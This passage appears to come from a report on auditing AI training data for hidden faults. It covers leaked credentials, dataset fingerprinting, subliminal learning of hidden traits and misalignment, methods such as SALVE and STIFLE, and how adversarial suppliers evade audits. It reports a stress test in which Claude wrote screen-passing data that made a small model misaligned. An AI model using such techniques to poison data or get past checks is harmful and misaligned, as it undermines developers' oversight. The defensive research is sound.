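Leaked credentials, the passwords and keys that give a program access to an account, are much easier to verify. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes how Truffle Security, which makes a scanner for leaked credentials, searched every public dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The company scanned 187 million files, tested whether the credentials it found still worked, and counted 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets. An earlier scan by the company had found nearly 12,000 in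 web data from Common Crawl, according to TechRadar's *Private API keys and passwords found in AI training dataset*.

The scanner searches for text in the format of a credential. It isn't a trained classifier, but it uses the same method of running a pass that takes little compute over all the data, then checking each hit. In the check, 6,121 of 6,802 logins for MongoDB, a database program, still connected. The count excludes the rest, so it contains almost no false positives, but it also omits any credential in a format the scanner doesn't recognize.

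A random sample would have shown that the problem exists, but the company had to search everything because each working key is a separate danger that somebody has to revoke. The keys varied greatly in importance. Half of the exposed MongoDB databases held less than 2.8 megabytes, and many seemed to belong to tutorials or hobby projects. But 223 keys gave full permission to change code on GitHub, including one from the founder of a widely used software registry. One key entered the data when somebody pasted it into a chatbot. It appeared in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations, and about 18 copies ended up in other datasets.

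### Telling two datasets apart

A content classifier needs examples of the fault. When the auditor has none, a reference dataset can take their place. A classifier two-sample test, the subject of *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016), works as follows:

1. Take equal numbers of rows from the audited dataset and the reference dataset, and label each row with its source.
2. Train a classifier on some of the rows to predict the label.
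3. Measure its accuracy on the n rows held out from training.
4. If the datasets came from the same source, the accuracy would be close to 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n.

On 10,000 held-out rows, that standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points. An accuracy of 52% is four standard deviations above chance, which would happen about once in 30,000 tests if the datasets had the same source. But the classifier misclassifies 48% of the rows, so it can detect a difference between the datasets without identifying the rows responsible.

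If the total variation distance between the datasets is δ, no classifier can be more accurate than ½(1 + δ). For each fault, the table gives this limit and the number of held-out rows needed for 80% power, assuming the datasets differ only in that fault.

| Fault | Best possible accuracy | Held-out rows for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Fault A | 50.01% | 99 million |
| Fault B | 50.5% | 62,000 |
| Fault C, all rows | 50.1% | 1.5 million |
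| Fault C, product comparisons only | 51% | 15,500 |

Accuracy is a poor statistic for faults A and B because it counts a row that proves the fault the same as a row on which the classifier is guessing. An auditor should also read the rows that the classifier assigns to the audited dataset most confidently. If the classifier has learned to recognize harmful answers, they will be near the top of that list.

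For fault C, the figure of 15,500 is about 7,700 comparisons from each dataset, the same as for a direct count. But the classifier must also learn that the verdict matters, and the training labels are only weakly related to the verdict. In the idealized embeddings from the previous section, one of 768 directions records the verdict and the others are noise. Suppose the auditor has 100,000 comparisons from each dataset and trains a linear classifier on half of them. The classifier partly fits the noise and reaches only about 50.2% accuracy on the other half, so the test detects fault C about 30% of the time. Testing whether the average embedding differs between the datasets requires no training and would detect the fault about 65% of the time on the same data.

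*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) gives two reasons for such losses. The test can't use the rows that trained the classifier, and counting right and wrong answers discards the classifier's confidence in each answer. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) addresses the second problem by using the classifier's predicted probabilities, which approximates the likelihood ratio. In the example, using the classifier's scores instead of its accuracy would raise the power from 30% to about 40%.

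Trained classifiers do better when the difference involves many features that a simple average would miss, which is common in real datasets.

### Datasets that people cannot tell apart

In 2011, the computer scientists Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a classifier to recognize which of twelve image datasets a picture came from, a task they called "Name That Dataset". The classifier did well, which they took as evidence that each dataset was biased in its own way. Developers later built much larger and more varied datasets, partly in the hope of removing such differences.

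Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with three of these newer collections: YFCC, which contains photographs from Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which contain images from across the web. They trained a neural network on a million images from each. It identified the source of 84.7% of new images, where guessing would give 33.3%. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. Even a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

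Liu and He also ran a control that auditors could copy. They drew three sets of images at random from a single collection and trained a network to tell them apart. With few enough images, the network memorized the training set perfectly, but its accuracy on held-out images stayed at chance, about 33%. High held-out accuracy therefore reflects a real difference between the sets, though not necessarily an important one.

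Text datasets are just as distinctive. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) compared C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, which different teams made from Common Crawl with similar filters. Later experiments used chatbot conversations and text written by different language models.

| Experiment | Sources to choose from | Chance | Classifier | People |
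|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and He, images | 3 | 33.3% | 84.7% | 45.4% |
| Mansour and Heckel, web text | 3 | 33.3% | 74.8% | not tested |
| Mansour and Heckel, C4 and FineWeb only | 2 | 50% | 88% | 63% |
| Suh and Chang, user messages to chatbots | 7 | 14.3% | 53.3% | not tested |
| *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, text from language models | 8 | 12.5% | 75.5% | not tested |

The human score for web text comes from only two researchers, who judged 100 passages each, so it is a rough figure.

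Mansour and Heckel tested what their classifier relied on by removing one kind of information at a time from C4 and FineWeb and retraining the classifier, and found that no single feature explained its accuracy. When a language model rewrote every passage sentence by sentence, accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 83.2%, so the exact wording mattered little. It fell to 66.0% when the rewriting model was also told to avoid unnecessary formatting. Removing line breaks, list markers and similar formatting from the original text lowered accuracy to 72.4%. A simple classifier that used only word frequencies scored 63.5%, about the same as the two researchers.

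Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, tested whether differences in subject could explain such results. They used seven collections of chatbot conversations, deleted telltale marks such as placeholders for names, and hid the chatbot's replies. They then took two collections at a time and selected subsets with the same mix of topics, tasks, follow-up types and lengths. Matching lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 3 to 6 percentage points, to between 75% and 83%, where chance is 50%. A report that compares datasets by topic can therefore miss most of what distinguishes them.

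*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) trained a classifier on text from eight language models and tested it on answers to an unfamiliar set of prompts. The classifier averaged 75.5%, so two synthetic datasets can be easy to separate just because different models wrote them.

### Shortcuts

A classifier uses whatever separates the datasets, even if it has nothing to do with their content. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) argues that this explains much of Liu and He's result. The three image collections have different typical resolutions, and resizing every image to the same size leaves slight traces of its original resolution. Saleknia and Sabokrou gave trained classifiers abstract textures with no content. When the textures were 100 pixels wide, a common size in DataComp, the classifiers assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. At 640 pixels, a common size in CC,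 they assigned 49% to 57% to CC.

Saleknia and Sabokrou propose measuring differences in content without training on the dataset labels. They computed embeddings of the images, grouped them into three clusters and checked how well the clusters matched the three datasets. The match was only 47%, so they conclude that classifiers greatly overstate the differences in content. But clusters follow the largest differences among the images, such as that between beaches and cars. A real difference between datasets can be much smaller, and Fault C would not show up at all in such a test.

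*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) provides better evidence that the content differs. A classifier trained only on a model's written descriptions of the images identified the source dataset 64% to 66% of the time, even though captions carry no trace of resizing. YFCC had more outdoor scenes with people, and DataComp had more digital graphics. A classifier given only each image's average colour scored 48.5%, mainly because YFCC's pictures are darker. A classifier given the full images scored 82.0%, so it probably used both content and superficial traces.

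Classifiers can also use shortcuts in text. DCLM, another web collection, is easy to recognize because its text extraction program often put blank lines between sentences. In a three-way test by Suh and Chang, restoring the telltale marks raised accuracy from 72.5% to 78.7%, and showing the chatbot's replies raised it to 94.2%.

Shortcuts can hide faults as well as cause false alarms. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) reviews evidence that neural networks tend to rely on simple features even when more informative ones are available. If every response from a supplier ended with an extra space, a classifier could reach 100% accuracy from the space alone, without learning anything about insults or product preferences. An auditor should therefore remove the features the classifier relied on, retrain it and examine the results again.

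### Which differences matter

Even after this cleaning, ordinary datasets remain easy to tell apart. WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, has an original and an expanded release. After removing duplicates between them, Suh and Chang could still tell which release a conversation came from 62.8% of the time, about 30 standard deviations above chance on their 14,000 test conversations. As with embedding distances, the auditor should therefore compare the result with results from pairs of trusted datasets, not with chance.

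Suh and Chang also made two datasets more alike by selecting a subset of each so that a trained classifier's scores had the same distribution in both. This also reduced differences in subject and task, in one case almost to the level between two random halves of the same dataset. An auditor could use this method to build a closer reference dataset, but if the classifier had learned to recognize the fault, the matching would remove that too.

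Mansour and Heckel point out a more basic limitation. If two datasets differ only in how much they draw from each of the same sources, a classifier will misjudge many rows, because each kind of row occurs in both. Fault C is an example, because it changes only the balance between the two products' wins.

Content classifiers detect an even narrower range of problems. One trained on poison recipes may miss instructions for fraud, and none would detect fault C unless somebody had chosen to measure product preference. A two-sample classifier could in principle detect a bias that nobody had named. But in realistic data, fault C would add at most about one percentage point of accuracy on the product comparisons, while a classifier can already tell two harmless releases of WildChat apart with accuracy nearly 13 points above chance.

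## Traits that the text does not show

A classifier can show that two datasets differ without showing what the difference means, and sometimes no amount of reading would reveal that meaning. A signal is legible if a careful reader with unlimited time would recognize it. All three faults in the invented dataset are legible, including fault C, which a reader could find by tallying the product comparisons.

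Suppose that a model instructed to love that product wrote the other 900,000 rows, none of which mentions it. The instructions might slightly change which words or numbers the model chose. A reader could count every word and find that some counts differ from those of a clean dataset, but nothing would connect the differences with the product.

Reading more rows helps only if the reader can recognize the signal. If a fraction p of the rows are faulty and the reader recognizes a share s of those, the probability of detecting the fault in a random sample of n rows is 1 − (1 − sp)ⁿ. For an illegible signal, s is zero, so the probability is zero however large the sample. Tallying features does not help either, because an illegible signal does not skew any feature in a way that would reveal the trait to the reader.

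In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) gave a model a hidden instruction and had it continue thousands of number sequences. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then tried to work out the instruction from examples over many rounds, with a score for each guess. It succeeded in all 5 runs where the instruction was to use only the digits 6 and 7, but failed in all 20 where the instruction was to love a certain animal.

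### Subliminal learning

The animal experiment comes from research on subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, first described. Their design has four steps:

1. The researchers give one copy of a model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of owls, either by instructing it or by fine-tuning it.
2. The teacher writes data about something else, such as number sequences, code or solutions to mathematics problems.
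3. A filter removes every row that refers to the trait.
4. The researchers fine-tune another copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining rows and ask it questions about the trait.

Student models trained on the output of teacher models that preferred owls named owls as their favourite animal much more often than they had before training. Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. One misaligned teacher, which gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, produced written reasoning on mathematics problems. The student trained on this reasoning became misaligned, even though a filter had kept only correct solutions with unobjectionable reasoning.

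The effect can be large. In a replication, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Under the best settings with the model's usual instructions, the share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. In an example of such rows from Hu and colleagues, a teacher model asked to continue 796, 689, 494 wrote 873, 762, 654, 546, 435, 324, 213, 102.

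Cloud and colleagues read many rows and found no sign of the traits. They also asked language models to classify the rows, but the models could not reliably detect the traits. Models with examples from the dataset in their context window could not do so either, even with hundreds or thousands of examples.

The trait usually passes only between copies of the same model. Number sequences from GPT-4.1 nano affected another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 influenced each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. Cloud and colleagues conclude that the rows contain patterns specific to one model, with no general meaning. They also prove that if the teacher and student started out identical, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher.

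A teacher can pass on a hidden trait without writing the training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student only on its own outputs, each of which a judge model scored once, and the student still picked up the judge's hidden trait. An auditor reading that text would be reading the student's own words.

The student may also acquire a trait slightly different from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers a preference for one of 30 colours, cities or animals and measured how much each of the 30 possible answers gained in the student. In 75.3% of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could increase the student's preference for green more than for emerald. Related traits tended to rise together in all five open models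 tested, and also when the teacher wrote chemical symbols, random tokens, code or mathematics solutions instead of numbers.

### What causes it and how far it reaches

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses little compute. LoRA leaves each weight matrix W unchanged and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + (α/r)BA. The rank r is the width of the thin matrices and limits how complex the change to W can be, while α scales the change. As the rank rose, the transferred preference grew, peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and then shrank. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead.

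The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The wolf student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when its system prompt identified it as Qwen, as in training. The figure was 12.9% with no system prompt and 19.9% with one that identified it as ChatGPT. Much of the learned preference was tied to the word "Qwen", since switching off LoRA's changes at that word alone removed most of the effect.

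In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) also found no effect in three models when they trained all the weights. They attribute the transfer to a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that changes its behaviour when added. On their account, the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activity in one direction, and the student learns a similar shift because that helps it predict the teacher's numbers. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the acquired preference. Across 16 animals, students tended to acquire the preferences that a steering vector could also produce directly. The explanation accounts for why the teacher and student need to share a model, because different models represent the same concept by different directions.

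Each row pushes the student only slightly along this direction, but the pushes are consistent, much like a diffuse bias. Blank and colleagues found that the student picked up the signal only with training algorithms that adjust the step size for each weight separately. With plain gradient descent, large updates to a small share of the weights overwhelmed this signal.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), however, found in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that the student learned a matching vector when they had used a steering vector to give the teacher its preference, but not when they had used an instruction, although the student's preference changed at least as much. Adding random noise to the weights that teacher and student share strengthened the transfer by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in another. Hadley and Gultepe take this as evidence that the signal travels through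 accidental connections in the weights. If so, teachers with similar preferences need not produce similar data. But Zhao and Zhong found that when two preferences had similar effects on the teacher's numbers, raising one in a student also tended to raise the other, so the connections are probably not entirely random.

The claim that the effect is an artifact of LoRA seems too strong. Hu and colleagues trained only the embedding matrix, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, without LoRA. The transfer became stronger, and it appeared in two Llama models that had shown almost none with standard LoRA training. Other details of the training matter too. Nief and colleagues used LoRA on Llama 3.1 and saw no effect. Hadley and Gultepe also used LoRA but trained on three times as many rows, and their Llama 3.1 students named the target animal almost every time.

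Still, three open models did not pick up the trait when researchers trained all the weights. This is good evidence that the danger is smaller for developers who train that way. It may be greatest for companies that offer cheap fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI does not disclose.

### Measuring a model's response to the data

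If an illegible signal affects a model in training, the model must respond to it somehow. An auditor can therefore run the data through the model and measure its response instead of studying the text alone. Two kinds of measurement are common:

- Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer as it reads a row. They resemble text embeddings, but they come from the model that the developer intends to train.
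- Gradients show how the activations would have to change for the model to find a row more probable. If the model had written the rows itself, the gradients would cancel out on average. Any consistent remainder reflects a difference between the model and whoever wrote the rows.

Hadley and Gultepe compared average activations on 512 rows from a teacher with an animal preference and 512 rows from the same model without one, and found no trace of the animal. Average gradients pointed partly towards the correct animal when a steering vector had created the preference, clearly in Gemma and less clearly in Llama. There was no sign of the animal in the gradients when an instruction had created the preference. Even the successful tests required knowing the correct direction for each animal beforehand, and an auditor would not have that information.

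The negative result for activations is weaker than it looks because it comes from only 512 rows. A sample of that size has 80% power only for shifts of at least 0.16 standard deviations, according to the formula for comparing averages along a known direction. With 30,000 rows from each source, the threshold would be about 0.02. Jürß and Liò did find traces of most biases by averaging over whole datasets, but their data were ordinary responses, not numbers.

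Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, use average activations to predict what a model will learn. They run every row through the untrained model, record the activations at the last token and average them to get a vector h for each layer. They then ask the untrained model test questions while adding a multiple of h to its activations a:

new activations = a + αh.

If the answers shift towards pandas, the method predicts that training on the data would cause the same shift. Unlike the AI audits in *Alignment Forecasting*, this method does not depend on a reader noticing anything. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite before training, after training, and with the averages added.

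| Hidden preference in the data | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

A keyword search and GPT-4o both found nothing in these datasets. The method predicted the direction of change correctly in three of four cases, though it greatly underestimated the change for Reagan. In the fourth, it predicted that the preference for New York City would rise, but the preference collapsed. Training on ordinary data lowered that preference even further, to 0.8%, so the hidden bias contributed little to the collapse. The predictions took about a fifth of the computing time of training.

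These results probably overstate what an auditor could achieve. Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but an auditor who doesn't know the outcome can't tell which value is best. The choice matters a lot. When the average came from only four rows, the prediction for Reagan fell from 17.6% at α = 2 to zero at α = 3.

Some of the shift may also be a general disturbance. In a test on harmful requests, adding twice the average from one dataset raised the unsafe rate from 40.75% to 47.25%, but subtracting twice the average also raised it, to 48%. Training on that dataset raised it only to 41.85%. Every row in the preference datasets came from a biased source, and Wang and colleagues did not test mixtures with normal rows, where averaging would dilute the signal. An auditor would also have to think of asking about the relevant subject, such as pandas.

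### Recovering the hidden instruction

The method of Hu and colleagues, called SALVE, can name the trait without a list of candidates. It searches for the system prompt that would make the untrained model most likely to write the dataset:

1. It puts 128 adjustable embeddings where the system prompt would go and tunes them so that the model predicts the dataset's responses as well as possible. The model itself does not change.
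2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the tuned embeddings into words.
3. It builds up the prompt sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict a batch of 256 rows.

The search is based on the model's average prediction error under each candidate prompt, which equals H + D. H is the randomness of the original responses, which no prompt can remove, and D measures how far the candidate's responses differ in distribution from the original ones. D is never negative, and it is zero for the prompt that produced the data. So with enough unfiltered rows, no other prompt can predict the data better, and in this sense the text contains the instruction even though no reader can see it.

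SALVE recovered a prompt naming the correct animal in 18 of 20 runs on the same datasets where GPT-5.4-mini had failed every time. One prompt described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". SALVE also succeeded on datasets from which student models had not picked up the trait. A trait can therefore be present in the data even when a particular way of training does not pass it on, so an auditor can't clear a dataset just because one trial run produced a normal model.

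When Hu and colleagues mixed the rows with unrelated numbers, SALVE began to identify the animal at about the concentration where students began to acquire the preference. It also found signs of sycophancy and misalignment in subsets of real preference data that carried those traits without showing them. On random subsets, it almost always returned generic prompts.

SALVE did much worse when a steering vector had given the teacher its preference, naming the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36 runs, its candidates included a prompt that named the animal, but it selected one that fitted the rows better. The prompts it recovers can also contain invented details, such as a digression about carbohydrates in a prompt otherwise about pleasing people. A single prompt can capture only a dataset's strongest tendencies. For a million varied rows, it might describe their tone and format but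 leave out a weak preference for one product.

### Comparing several datasets from one teacher

In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (2026), Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues take another approach to finding an unknown trait. They assume that the auditor has datasets on several subjects, all from the same teacher. If the teacher has a hidden trait, training on any of the datasets should change the student in a similar way, but the skills the student learns should vary more from one dataset to another.

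The method, STIFLE, fine-tunes the same model separately on each dataset and records the change in its weights, Δⱼ. It then computes the average change, Δ̄, and a matrix S that records how much the changes vary in each direction. The estimated direction of the trait is

û = S⁻¹Δ̄, scaled to length 1.

This roughly divides the average change in each direction by its variance. A trait with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01 gets a weight of 100, while a skill with an average of 3 and a variance of 3 gets a weight of 1, so the trait stands out even though its average change is smaller.

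Egan and colleagues tested STIFLE on animal preferences in ten tasks, including number sequences, lists of minerals, code and news summaries. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine and subtracted some or all of it from the weight change. Doing so removed the acquired preference with almost no loss of performance on the tasks they scored.

To find out what the trait was, they subtracted several times the full amount, which exaggerates the model's movement along that direction. The model then began mentioning the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" An auditor could notice this without already suspecting that the trait involved an animal. When they subtracted even more, the answers became incoherent.

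STIFLE always returns a direction, even when the teacher has no hidden trait, so someone has to check what the direction does. It also requires several datasets from the same teacher and a training run on each. The experiments used only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, with rank-8 LoRA, and gave the teacher the same instruction in every task. A trait that the teacher showed in only some tasks would be harder to find.

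### Testing the trained model as well

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that eleven data-level defences were insufficient against one kind of poisoned data. They infer that developers should audit the trained model as well as the data.

Eleven failures do not prove that every audit of the data must fail. Jürß and Liò later found traces of the bias in data of this kind, and SALVE can recover some traits that no reader can see. But Jürß and Liò got their best results with responses from an unbiased copy of the same model, and SALVE requires access to a suitable model's internals. An auditor who receives a dataset of unknown origin may have neither, so the inference is still sound as practical advice.

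Testing the model can also be efficient. An auditor who asks for the model's favourite animal needs only about eight answers to detect, with 80% power, a rise from 8.9% to 50.4% in the share naming wolves. Detecting a rise from 9% to 13% takes about 350 answers. The auditor would not detect either rise by reading the number sequences, however many they read.

An audit can miss a trait if it asks the wrong question or asks it in the wrong setting. A test for emerald may miss a new preference for green, and a test without the system prompt used in training may miss the wolf student's preference almost entirely. Draganov and colleagues report that their own audits of trained models detected the problem only some of the time. Auditors should therefore test related traits together and repeat the questions under the system prompts used in training and in deployment.

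A trial run on a small post-training set takes little compute. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on the panda data in 42 minutes on one graphics processor. The trial should use the same base model and training method as the real run, since a trait may transfer to the model under one method but not another. A trial is much harder to arrange for a pretraining corpus, because the finished model exists only after the developer has paid for the whole run, and a smaller trial model might not pick up the same traits.

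## Auditing data supplied by an adversary

The calculations so far treat faulty rows as accidents. A supplier who plants a fault on purpose can also try to keep the auditor from finding it. The chance of success depends on what the supplier knows or controls:

- The method. A supplier who knows which classifier scores the rows can run it on the data first. If the auditor is a language model, like the agent that Egler and colleagues tested, the supplier can also include text meant to mislead it.
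- The sample. The supplier may be able to predict which rows the auditor will read, or may even choose them.
- The reference dataset. A supplier who also provides the "normal" data can give it the same bias.
- The number of attempts. A supplier who can resubmit after every rejection may eventually get through by luck.

### Why a secret uniform draw works

Suppose the auditor draws the sample uniformly at random, keeps the choice secret, and draws only after the supplier can no longer change the dataset. The position of the faulty rows then makes no difference to the chance of finding one. The proof is short:

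1. The supplier fixes a dataset of N rows and puts K faulty rows wherever it likes.
2. The auditor picks n rows. Each of the C(N, n) possible samples is equally likely, whatever the supplier did.
3. Exactly C(N − K, n) of those samples contain no faulty row. This number depends on K but not on where the faulty rows are.
4. The auditor therefore misses them all with probability C(N − K, n) / C(N, n), the same as for faults that arose by accident.

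Sampling 11,910 rows uniformly still gives a 95% chance of detecting fault A, whether the supplier scattered the 250 harmful answers or put them all in the last file. Placement doesn't matter for fault C either, because the expected number of wins in a uniform sample depends only on the totals. The supplier can still plant fewer faulty rows or make them harder to recognize.

No way of choosing n rows does better than uniform sampling against a supplier who knows the auditor's rule. For any sample of n rows, the share of possible placements of the K faulty rows that avoid the sample is C(N − n, K) / C(N, K), which equals the probability in step 4. Every sampling rule therefore has the same chance of missing the fault, averaged over all placements. A rule that beats uniform sampling for some placements must do worse for others, and the supplier can choose one of those.

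Concentrating on suspicious rows is less useful when the supplier knows the auditor will do it. Suppose the auditor uses nine tenths of an 11,910-row budget on the most suspicious tenth of the dataset. If the supplier puts fault A in the other 900,000 rows, the detection probability falls from 95% to 28%. An auditor who expects an adversary should read a full uniform sample first and add suspicious rows to it.

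### When the supplier can predict the sample

A sample of 11,910 rows contains about three of fault A's harmful answers on average. A supplier who knew the sample in advance would only have to replace those three, and the other 247 would remain in the dataset.

Companies have exploited predictable audits. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators looked for scam advertisements by searching Meta's public ad library for certain keywords and celebrity names. Meta monitored those searches, ran them repeatedly itself and deleted the ads it found. This gave a false impression of compliance and spared Meta the cost of checking advertisements systematically.

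Godinot and colleagues, like the next two teams discussed here, study fairness audits of models. Applying their results to training data is an inference, though much of the sampling arithmetic is the same. In the setting Godinot and colleagues study, a company's model makes yes-or-no decisions, and the auditor compares the share of yes decisions in two groups of people. If the company knows which 400 people the auditor will ask about, 200 from each group, it can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing two answers.

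Their protocol hides the auditor's choice:

1. The two sides agree on a large set of candidate cases.
2. The company records its model's answer to every case and sends the auditor a digest, a short code that commits it to those answers.
3. The auditor picks a random subset and fetches the answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that keeps the owner of a database from learning which entries somebody looked up.

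The auditor also includes some cases, called canaries, for which they already know the model's real answer. A changed canary reveals the manipulation. If the company changes m of n answers, k canaries reveal it with probability

1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ,

where q is the chance that the company fails to recognize a canary. When the sample is hidden, n is the number of candidate cases.

In one simulation, a company tried to hide half of the gap between racial groups in COMPAS, a dataset about predicting reoffending. When the company knew the auditor's sample, it had to change 39 of 1,389 answers, and 50 canaries detected the manipulation 67.9% of the time. When the sample was hidden, Godinot and colleagues assumed the company would change 156 of 2,778 answers, which raised detection to 90.0%. In a hate speech dataset where one group made up 8% of the cases, hiding the sample raised detection only from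 1.5% to 2.8%.

The COMPAS figure probably overstates the benefit. The theorem behind it gives a number of changes sufficient for the company to pass, but not the smallest such number. Here that number is more than the company could make, so in the simulation the company erases the gap entirely. By a rough calculation, about 94 changes would give it the same 80% chance of passing, and the canaries would catch those about 75% of the time.

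Copying the whole dataset and reading the sample in private is often simpler than private retrieval, and an auditor of training data should do this if the supplier allows it. The text of the invented dataset takes up about 1.2 gigabytes. In the tests that Godinot and colleagues report, one private retrieval from a database of about that size took 0.12 seconds and transferred nearly 0.9 megabytes. Fetching 11,910 rows this way would transfer about 10 gigabytes, far more than the dataset itself. Private retrieval is useful when the supplier refuses to hand over a full copy.

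### When the supplier chooses the sample

Some audits let the audited party select the evidence. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, tested how much a company could gain from this. Their measure is the disparate impact ratio, which is the lower of two groups' rates of favourable decisions divided by the higher. Regulators often require at least 0.8. The auditor sees only the company's sample, but a supervisory authority can compare it with the full data.

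They used seven datasets, six about income, employment and similar subjects and one about bank fraud. For each, they built altered versions that looked fairer but stayed as close as possible to the original. They then drew 100 samples from each altered version and ran seven statistical tests on each sample to check whether it represented the original data. Two of the tests used MMD, the distance between datasets described earlier. The table gives the highest ratio in any sample that passed all seven tests.

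| Dataset | True ratio | Best undetected, 10% sample | Best undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no improvement |
| Travel time | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

In three of the seven datasets, the company could reach the threshold of 0.8 without failing a test. Two of these started close to it. The third, bank fraud, started at 0.35, but only about 1% of its cases are positive, so changing a few of them was enough. In every dataset, larger samples left less room for manipulation.

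The company can also draw many samples in private and submit the best one. If an altered sample has a 10% chance of passing the tests, 30 draws have a 96% chance of producing at least one that passes.

A supplier of training data could probably hide a rare fault even more easily. One in twenty honest samples of 11,910 rows contains none of fault A's harmful answers, so no test could show that a sample without them was selected dishonestly. To hide fault C in a sample of 38,600 rows, the supplier would have to remove about 77 surplus wins. Comparing product verdicts in the sample and the full dataset might reveal this, but a general comparison of embeddings almost certainly would not.

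Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors not to let the audited party choose the sample freely. They also recommend large samples, several different tests and, where possible, a right to see the full dataset or request more data. For training data, the auditor should insist on drawing the sample, because the tests are too weak to replace a random draw.

### When the data change after the draw

A clean sample gives no assurance about a dataset that the supplier can still edit. In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) work out how much a company can change its model after an audit. They assume the company may deploy any model that gives the same answers as the original on the cases the auditor checked.

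Suppose a model decides 1,000 loan applications, 500 from each of two groups, and approves half of each group. By changing 500 decisions, the company could approve everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Each decision that the auditor has checked prevents at most one of these changes. After an audit of 100 decisions, the company can therefore still create a gap of at least 80 percentage points. In general, the gap can grow by at least

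(N − B) / s,

where N is the number of decisions that the company would want to change, B is the number that the auditor can check, and s is the size of the larger group. The bound holds even if the auditor picks the most useful decisions to check.

In experiments with real classifiers, the gap grew by less than this, because these models can't change each answer independently. Checking cases near the decision boundary also constrained the company more than checking random ones. Verma and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no strategy beats uniform sampling when the model is flexible enough. A dataset is closer to this worst case, since a supplier can rewrite any row without affecting the others. An auditor who reads 11,910 rows out of a million does not constrain the other 988,090 unless something prevents the supplier from changing them.

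### Repeated attempts against one screen

If the auditor draws a fresh sample for each submission, and each sample has a 95% chance of detecting fault A, a supplier who keeps resubmitting data with that fault has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

The auditor can correct for this by limiting the number of attempts and taking a larger sample each time. If the supplier gets ten attempts, each sample needs a 99.5% chance of detecting the fault to keep the total chance of passing below 5%. For fault A, that takes about 21,000 rows, less than twice as many as before. The auditor should report only that the dataset failed, because a supplier who learns which row revealed the fault could remove that row and leave the other faulty ones. Scanning the whole dataset after any failure is safer still.

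If a screen always gives the same verdict on the same row, as a trained classifier does, the supplier can look for faulty rows that pass, and screening a larger sample won't catch them. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a stress test at Anthropic in which Claude, given enough attempts against a known screen, could write training data that passed it and still made a small model misaligned. An auditor should therefore keep at least one check that the supplier can't test its data against.

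An auditor should also choose the reference dataset independently of the supplier and keep it secret. According to Verma and colleagues, earlier work showed that an auditor's private prior knowledge can limit manipulation under certain conditions, but not if the company knows it too.

### Fixing the dataset before the draw

The supplier can prove that it hasn't changed the data by publishing a cryptographic commitment, which uses cryptographic hashes to identify the data. Changing one character of a text completely changes its hash, and with a good hash function nobody can find two texts that have the same hash.

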